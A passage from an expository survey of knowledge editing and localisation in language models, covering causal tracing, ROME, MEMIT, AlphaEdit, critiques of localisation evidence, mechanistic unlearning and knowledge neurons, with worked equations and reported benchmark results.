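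Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. If a model holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. A search that removes every circuit with negative noise and keeps every circuit with positive noise can add up these small effects until they overwhelm the answer, even when the decomposition is correct. No practical edit would select circuits this way. An engineer erasing a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the subcomponents that matter for biology, and that selection would be very unlikely to match the signs of the noise on a question about Paris.

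This probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. To keep the search from exploiting noise in single passages, the researchers made it use the same masks on all 128 passages in a batch. With tens of thousands of masks to adjust, it could still exploit some noise, but masks that ruin 128 passages at once look more like a systematic flaw. The researchers expect that the decomposition can be made much more robust, and say they don't know whether the present one is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to add up to an account of the model.

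Bracket closing shows how this gap affects the search for a mechanism. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing ">". The researchers found 14 subcomponents that produce the right prediction when all the others are off. Those 14 fail completely if an adversarial search can switch other subcomponents partly back on. For the shorter prompt "< u", the researchers selected a set of 162 subcomponents to withstand adversarial masks. The smaller set identifies the main route by which the model closes the bracket, but an engineer who wanted to change that mechanism would have to consider something closer to the larger set.

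So the second premise, that some method can find a model's mechanisms, has only partial support. VPD finds interpretable pieces of the weights whose number doesn't grow when the method is given more capacity, and which can be removed one selection at a time with modest damage in most cases. But its predictions about which pieces are unimportant hold for typical ablations and fail for some combinations, and nobody has a general way to tell beforehand whether they will hold for a given edit. An edit to one subcomponent needs a check on text where that subcomponent should be inactive, and an edit that switches off hundreds of them to remove a whole subject needs a much wider check.

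## How a stored fact is located and overwritten

The best-known knowledge editors are older than VPD and divide the model more coarsely, into whole MLP layers or the two weight matrices in each. Researchers choose a layer by experiment, then use a formula to change one of its matrices so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. Meng and colleagues published both steps in 2022, as causal tracing and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and many later editors are variations on them.

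### Causal tracing

A model that knows the landmark completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". To find the activations that carry this fact, an experimenter garbles the subject, then puts back one clean activation at a time to see how much of the right answer returns. This takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and a program saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
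2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses information about which landmark the prompt names. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
3. In the restored run, the model reads the same noisy prompt, but the program overwrites the residual stream at one token and one layer with the saved clean version. The later layers compute as usual from there.

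Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer *o* in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability when the program restores the state *h*. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of *h* are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to, say, 0.300, that state's indirect effect would be 0.299, about a third of the total. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the model. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together (ten MLP layers in this example), so a peak on the map may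 mark a region rather than a single layer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. In the Space Needle prompt, that token is "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also helped, as expected. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's contributions recovered 1.6.

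In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but held the MLP layers' outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, because they had helped only when higher MLP layers could process them. The researchers therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model respond to the subject's name by adding stored information about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

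The layer to which a fact is traced can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third phrasing. For the Space Needle, the traced layer moved from 18 to 14. These are only a few prompts, but an editing method has to pick one layer for all phrasings of a fact. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, found facts in smaller GPT-2 models spread over attention heads and MLP layers at many depths. According to Hase and colleagues, the traced location of a fact hardly predicts which layer is best to edit.

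### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Tracing finds activations, but an editor has to change weights. Viewing the MLP layer as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives the matching key connects the two. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a version of this view in which each neuron is one memory. The weights leading into the neuron are its key, which matches some pattern in the text, and the weights leading out are its value, which makes the words that tend to follow that pattern more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still builds on this view.

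ROME treats the whole layer as a single key-value store. The key *k* is the full list of neuron activations at one token, and the layer's second weight matrix *W* maps it to the value $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Any list of activations can serve as a key, so the store has no fixed number of entries.

The relevant key for Paris is the one at the last token of its name. In "Paris is a city in the country of", that key doesn't depend on the words after "Paris", because the computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. The key would be the same if the sentence continued with the river or the mayor instead. On this account, the value has to contain everything the layer contributes about Paris, and later attention selects the part relevant to the prompt. To change only the country, an editor has to find a new value that keeps the rest.

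The direction of the question also matters, because a prompt that names Italy and asks for its cities doesn't produce the Paris key. Meng and colleagues accordingly describe their edits as directional, and they need two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

### Deriving the ROME edit

To move Paris to Italy, ROME needs three quantities:

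- The key $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Paris", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
- The target value $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model answer "Italy" when the layer outputs it in place of the old value. A search by gradient descent finds it without changing any weights, under the penalty on "Paris is a" that discourages other changes to the subject.
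- The key covariance $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys that the layer already handles. The columns of *K* are keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, so *C* is large in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

The derivation assumes that training left *W* as the matrix that best turns the old keys *K* into their values *V*, in the sense of least squared error. Such a matrix satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as it can while producing the new value exactly:

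$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies

$$(\hat W K - V)K^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the condition on *W* leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the edit:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

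Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the expression for Λ. The matrix that ROME adds has rank one, like a VPD subcomponent. It reads from the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and writes along Λ. But ROME constructs this matrix for a specific edit, whereas VPD searches for subcomponents that the trained model already contains.

### When an edit leaks

The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For any key *k*, the layer's output changes by

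$$(\hat W - W)\,k = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

So every key receives the same change, scaled by its share *s*, which is 1 for the edited key. An example with two neurons makes this concrete. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, let the Paris key be (1, 0), and let its new value be (0, 1). The old value is (1, 0), so the requested change is (−1, 1), and the edit is

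$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

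With this *C*, an edit leaks to every key that isn't perpendicular to the edited one. If (0.6, 0.8) is the key for Lyon, Lyon also receives 60% of the change meant for Paris. Whether the model then places Lyon in Italy depends on how the later layers respond, but the edited layer cannot prevent the leak. The same arithmetic lets an edit carry over to new contexts. If (0.6, 0.8) were instead the key for Paris after an unusual opening sentence, a 60% share would be too small for the edit to carry over.

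The covariance reduces the leak where it would do the most damage. Suppose that the sample of ordinary text contains (1, 0) once, (0, 1) once and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix}$$

and the share that reaches (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. But (0, 1), which received nothing before, now gets −0.64, so its output shifts by almost two-thirds of the change in the opposite direction. ROME minimises the total disturbance over the sample, and it does so here by protecting the common key at the expense of a rare one.

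The update also becomes enormous when the denominator in Λ is close to zero. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the update were both outside their usual range by a factor of about a thousand. Earlier work had linked such failures to subjects that are a single token at the very start of the prompt. Editing Germany's capital with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt did not cause this kind of damage.

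### What ROME achieved

On CounterFact, fine-tuning had failed on either the paraphrases or the neighbours. ROME succeeded on 99.9% of edits to GPT-J and 99.1% of their paraphrases, and 78.9% of the neighbours kept their answer. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from edited copies of GPT-2 XL. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, though they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

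Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which they took to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Yao and colleagues later found evidence for part of this account. After a ROME edit, the new answer appeared mainly at the edited layer, and attention heads then carried it to the end of the prompt.

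But the edited fact doesn't behave quite like a learned one. Benz and colleagues multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding at each layer to see which tokens scored highest. When the unedited GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached the top at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already at the top by layer 24. The edit produces the intended output for the prompt, but it seems to insert the answer directly into the residual stream instead of changing how the model normally recalls a birthplace.

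### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and each edit ignores what earlier ones needed. On GPT-J it worked well for up to 10 edits and was already deteriorating at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the requested changes in a matrix *R*, then looks for the update Δ with the least squared error over old and new pairs combined:

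$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlaps among the edits, so if a batch contains new facts about both Paris and Lyon, the solution allows for the effect of each edit on the other.

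*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT counts any deviation from it as an error to be minimized. In the two-neuron example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would make half of the change, so the output for (1, 0) would become (0.5, 0.5). The output for (0.6, 0.8) would shift by 0.3 of the full change instead of 0.6.

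MEMIT also spreads the edit over a range of layers that tracing suggests are involved (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the state that the last of these layers should produce for each subject. It then updates the layers in order, rerunning the model between updates to measure the remaining gap to that state. The update to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest. Each matrix therefore changes less than if it alone stored the facts, and later updates can correct for what earlier ones missed.

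After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, ROME scored about 50% on the edited facts, their paraphrases and neighbouring facts, no better than choosing at random between the old answer and the new. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% respectively. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT on the edited facts, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text.

### AlphaEdit: keeping away from directions in use

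MEMIT inserted its 10,000 facts in a single batch. In practice, facts change one after another, so an engineer would edit the same model repeatedly. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues tried to guarantee that such a sequence leaves existing knowledge unchanged. If an update gives zero for every stored key, it can't change any stored value, however large the update is. AlphaEdit therefore lets the update read only from the null space, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all stored keys.

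To find these directions, the program collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes the eigenvectors of their covariance, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use it. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. If $\hat U$ holds those directions as columns, $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ is the matrix that removes everything else, and the update becomes

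$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The term with $K_p$ protects those edits, and the identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

The covariance from the earlier example has eigenvalue 10 along (0.6, 0.8) and eigenvalue 1 along (0.8, −0.6). If the threshold is between 1 and 10, the second direction counts as unused. The table compares the share of the change that each key receives when the simple edit passes through *P*.

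| Key | Simple edit (*C* = identity) | ROME with the sampled covariance | Simple edit after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.8), common | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| (0, 1), rare | 0 | −0.64 | −0.48 |

The projection protects the common key completely, but the edit loses about a third of its strength because (1, 0) lies partly along the protected direction. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in real models, where an edit gets weaker the more its key overlaps with the directions that stored keys fill. The edit still leaks considerably into the rare key, because the direction treated as unused wasn't empty.

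Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in sequence. On LLaMA3 (8B), AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits and MEMIT on 65.7%. Fang and colleagues also reported that the projection improved existing editors by 36.7% on average. In the three methods' original results on GPT-J, the scores stayed about the same as the task grew.

| Method and task on CounterFact | Edits | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Neighbours before editing |
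| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in sequence | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |

### Where these methods stood in 2026

AlphaEdit's scores have been reproduced, but the explanation for them is less well supported. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the original code on all three original models and obtained nearly the same scores for edited facts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The edited models often generated incoherent text, though the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the code. On other models, edit success was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% for Gemma2-2B, and the edits barely changed Phi3-3.8B. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which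 may break the assumption that a change in the matrix reaches the stream unaltered. Performance fell sharply at around 5,000 edits, beyond the range that Fang and colleagues had tested.

The guarantee fails because real models have no unused directions. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out that the covariance of stored keys typically has no zero eigenvalues, so the true null space is empty and every edit slightly changes the outputs for stored keys, as in the two-neuron example. They measured how far these outputs drifted over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's drift kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit had dropped the penalty for disturbing stored knowledge, and their editor restores it.

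Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, switched off AlphaEdit's projection. On Llama-3-8B the results hardly changed, because only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold and *P* leaves nearly all the others unchanged. Changing the strength of the penalty on the update's size affected the results much more. When they lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, results on neighbouring facts improved, but results on the edits and their paraphrases got much worse. AlphaEdit seems to work mostly by keeping each update small, rather than by finding directions that existing knowledge doesn't use.

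Yang and colleagues therefore penalise changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method had a neighbour score of 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and 99.9% of its edits succeeded. In the same sequential test, 48.0% of MEMIT's edits and 33.8% of ROME's succeeded. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over up to 2 million edits, but only 52.4% of its edits succeeded in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so its results depend heavily on the test.

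The usual tests also overstate how well all these editors would work in use. When a new answer has several tokens, many tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while scoring the later ones. A mistake at the start of the answer therefore can't lead the edited model into further mistakes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model wrote the answer itself than under teacher forcing, and the weakest methods dropped the most.

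In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. After sequential edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, and 55.5% of the time on paraphrases. With ROME, the rate fell to near zero. On a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, the figure for AlphaEdit was 46%. Some edited reasoning models produced the right next token, then returned to the outdated fact as they reasoned further.

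SCR, a simple alternative to weight editing, stores new facts as text outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. It reached 90% on the DeepSeek model and beat every weight editor that Ren and colleagues tested. It makes each answer slower and leaves the old fact in the weights, but for keeping a model's answers up to date, it is a stronger competitor than the fine-tuning that ROME originally outperformed.

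## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best in the middle layers, where causal tracing also peaked, and took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. An engineer who then edits the fact that Paris is in France at the layer identified by tracing assumes that this layer stores the fact, that an edit there will work, and that it will work better there than elsewhere. Some of these assumptions can be true while others are false. A late layer might store nothing about Paris, yet an edit could make it add a strong enough signal for "Italy" to the residual stream to outweigh "France". That edit would succeed without showing where "France" came from. A layer could also store the fact alongside so much other information that an edit in another layer would do less harm.

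Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, which can agree even when the results for individual facts differ. For example, ROME might work best at layer 6 for every fact, while tracing points to layer 6 for most facts but to layer 18 for a fact about Paris. The averages would still match, but anyone who followed the trace for the Paris fact would edit the wrong layer.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

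Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

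If an edit raised the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score would be about 0.90. The tracing score is similarly the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovers.

The traces alone were hard to reconcile with the usual account. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9 (counting the first layer as 1), but many facts had their strongest traces outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still had an average score of 99%.

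The trace did not show where to edit. Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and edit success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the score of an edit to fact *i* at layer *l*:

$$\text{score}_{i,l} \approx \alpha_l + \beta_l\, t_{i,l}$$

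Here $\alpha_l$ is a constant for each layer and $t_{i,l}$ is the tracing effect. Dropping either term shows how much it contributes.

| What the regression uses | Share of the variance in edit success explained |
| --- | --- |
| The tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| The edited layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once an engineer knows which layer ROME will edit, the trace of the particular fact improves the prediction by about 0.1 percentage points.

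The 94.7% figure probably reflects mostly the last layer's failures, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Scores that high also left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, for scores based on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

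### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

A mismatch between the two tasks could also explain the result. Tracing measures what restores the right answer after noise has hidden the subject, while ROME edits the model to give a wrong answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing task, some closer to tracing.

| Task | Input, for the Paris fact | What the edit tries to do |
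| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary edit | the normal prompt | make "Italy" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | the normal prompt | produce whatever the model answered when noise hid "Paris" |
| Fact Erasure | the normal prompt | make "France" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | the normal prompt | make "France" even more likely |
| Fact Forcing | the prompt with noise added to "Paris" | make "France" more likely |

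They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, editing either one layer or five neighbouring layers, to match the five they restored together in tracing. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left far more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It hardly helped even with erasing a fact, where knowing the storage location might seem most useful.

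Fact Forcing with fine-tuning was a partial exception. Tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments, and the improvement was statistically significant. The noisy input seems to be the cause, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference. But few engineers would want to edit a model's answers to noisy prompts, and even in this task a fixed layer in the early to middle part of the model was a better choice than the traced one.

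An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough change at one layer could override what five or ten others contribute. They did not test this hypothesis, and noted that it would be surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

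Later studies of edited models fit the idea that an edit overrides the stored fact. When ROME moved Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, the new answer appeared many layers earlier than the original had. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compared successful and failed edits across several methods and found that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer. Kholmovaia (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reports that an editor's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when a mechanism shared by many edits was blocked during editing. The paper concludes that such edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. If so, an edit has to be made where it can outweigh the stored answer, which need not be where that answer is stored.

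Tracing still had some value because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English prompts, whole layers, and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) adds that researchers concentrate on facts because they are the easiest kind of knowledge to edit and score, so the patterns may not hold for other things models learn.

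Smaller components don't necessarily make the search more useful. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) describes an editor that first scores every parameter in every layer for its contribution to each fact, which often takes longer than the edit itself. When the researchers ran this search on only a quarter of the facts, edits succeeded about as often and disturbed unrelated facts less than after a full search. They infer that models store similar facts near one another. Another possible explanation is that the editor needs a generally suitable set of parameters and gains little from finding the ones for each fact.

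### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

When editing a candidate location changes a model's behaviour as expected, researchers often treat the change as evidence that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed a case in which this evidence looked as strong as it could be but was still misleading.

Their case concerned truthfulness rather than a stored fact. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, had made the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output by the average difference between the head's activations on true and false answers.

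Wang and Veitch repeated this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They also made the same change to 16 heads drawn at random, and did this 16 times. Changing the selected heads worked much better (p of about 2 × 10⁻⁸), and changing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have accepted this as a good control.

But the same activations had determined both which heads to change and how to change them. A head with an inaccurate probe would also get a noisy correction, so the random heads may have failed because their edits were poor. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at any given set of heads. They trained the model to prefer true answers over false ones, and allowed the training to add only

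$$(a \cdot o)\, W b$$

to the residual stream at each layer, where *o* holds the outputs of all the layer's heads and *W* is the matrix that converts them into an update to the stream. The vector *b* determines what the edit writes, and they kept it at zero except at the chosen heads. The vector *a* determines how strongly the edit applies to a particular input.

With these edits, training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all heads the same way. Training the random sets often worked just as well, even for sets that had failed before. Because 16 heads might have given the training too much freedom, Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched training on the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

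Truthfulness can't be localised to one head if several unrelated heads control it equally well. The single-head edits are also a little less local than they sound, because *a* can take in the output of every head in the layer even when *b* writes through only one. The selected heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have a special connection with what the model treats as true, but the success of an edit to them was not evidence for that connection.

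The same reasoning applies to knowledge edits. ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model answer "Italy", and a search that powerful can succeed at many layers. A fair test of a location must compare it with others, using the best edit for each. The requirement is stricter for monitoring, because if training at unrelated heads can change how truthful a model is, someone who watches only the 16 selected heads could miss the change.

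### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but think a different kind of localisation would help. They use the term "output tracing" for any method that, like causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. They suspect that such methods favour components that put the answer into the requested form over those that supply it.

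Their alternative relies on a two-stage account of recall. When a model reads a basketball player's name, certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the sport and turn it into an answer. If an engineer trains the extraction stage to answer "golf", "basketball" may remain in the stream, and a differently worded question could still produce it as the answer. Changing the lookup should alter what every later component receives.

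Guo and colleagues located the lookup for athletes by training probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations, then choosing the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for probing, so they worked backwards from the answer using path patching, which corrupts a single connection between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect it most through those components.

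They fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and averaged the results over the three models. Training rewarded the new answers and penalised changes to other facts and to ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components picked by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random. They also tried training all the MLP layers and training the whole model.

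In the main task, the researchers edited a model to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, using prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and then tested it with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to these questions, where they were more than 40% more accurate on the new answers than edits based on other localisation methods. On CounterFact too, lookup edits carried over best to paraphrases and multiple choice, and they damaged neighbouring facts slightly less. The choice of components mattered much less when the task was to make the model say that every player of one sport played golf.

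The researchers then tested whether the old facts were still in the model. They retrained it on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. The retraining contained nothing about the second half, so any correct answers about them must have come from information that survived the edit. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. The test was informative only in this task, because the models relearned the original facts too easily after the sport-to-golf edits, whatever the method, and barely relearned them after the CounterFact edits.

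Probes gave similar results. Probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on output tracing, and did so least often after lookup edits. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the lookup layers using probes for the same three sports. Training those layers was always likely to change what the probes could read.

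These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less directly than they appear to. Hase's group mainly tested whether an edit changes the answer to the edited prompt, and with ROME, editing nearly any layer can do that. Guo and colleagues used harder tests that could show differences between locations. They also chose components for groups of facts, so their results support editing a particular stage of recall, but not searching for where an individual fact is stored. When they split 64 CounterFact facts into four batches, partly to see whether different facts need different locations, the edits carried over to multiple-choice questions only marginally better.

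The baselines include random MLP layers and all MLP layers, but they also omit a block of neighbouring layers chosen by trying several and keeping the best. If such a block did equally well, the mechanistic analysis would have added an explanation but no practical advantage. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier unlearning attempt that targeted the MLP layers holding traces of the knowledge and failed to remove it. Researchers are starting to build tests for this kind of dispute, such as *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods localise.

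### One fact, many neurons

Rewording a prompt can change the layer where tracing locates a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, examined whether it also changes which neurons are identified. If a fact is stored in a few "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers, as a popular account holds, every paraphrase of a question should lead to roughly the same neurons.

Chen and colleagues scored each fact by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing by the number found for any phrasing. For example, if three phrasings of a question about Paris each lead to four neurons, and two of the ten different neurons turn up twice, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. Three localisation methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent in Llama-3-8B, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2.

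The consistency threshold was lenient. Even the consistent facts in Llama-3-8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons were identified for only one phrasing. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03.

To test whether this mattered for editing, the researchers erased facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero, first for the neurons of one phrasing and then for those of all phrasings together. In the results for Llama-3-8B, the first three scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

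| Facts and neurons erased | Same question | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent, one phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent, all phrasings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent, all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing had almost no effect on the paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing did affect them, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity and damaged its answers to unrelated questions.

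Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons are tied to particular questions more than to facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use for each question. An erasure method that takes account of consistency across phrasings did 8% and 9% better than two baselines on Llama-3-8B. But some of the apparent scatter could come from errors in the localisation methods, and the three that agree could share an error. The edits were also crude, scoring only about a third even on the question used to locate the neurons. The results could also arise without separate neurons for each question. If several groups of neurons can each supply "France" whatever the wording, the others could still supply it after one group is erased.

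Shone and Dunlap found evidence for several routes of this kind in their November 2026 study of neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, they describe facts as both distributed and interpretable. For Paris, one might expect to find neurons for France, the French language and other French cities.

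This result suggests that a fact can be readable even when it is spread over many neurons. That helps monitoring, since a program could recognise the related concepts when they become active together. It helps editing much less, because a neuron that pushes the model towards "France" for Paris may do the same for Lyon. Changing enough of these neurons to move Paris to another country could also disrupt other facts that use them, which may partly explain why erasing the neurons for every phrasing did so much damage.

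### How separable facts are

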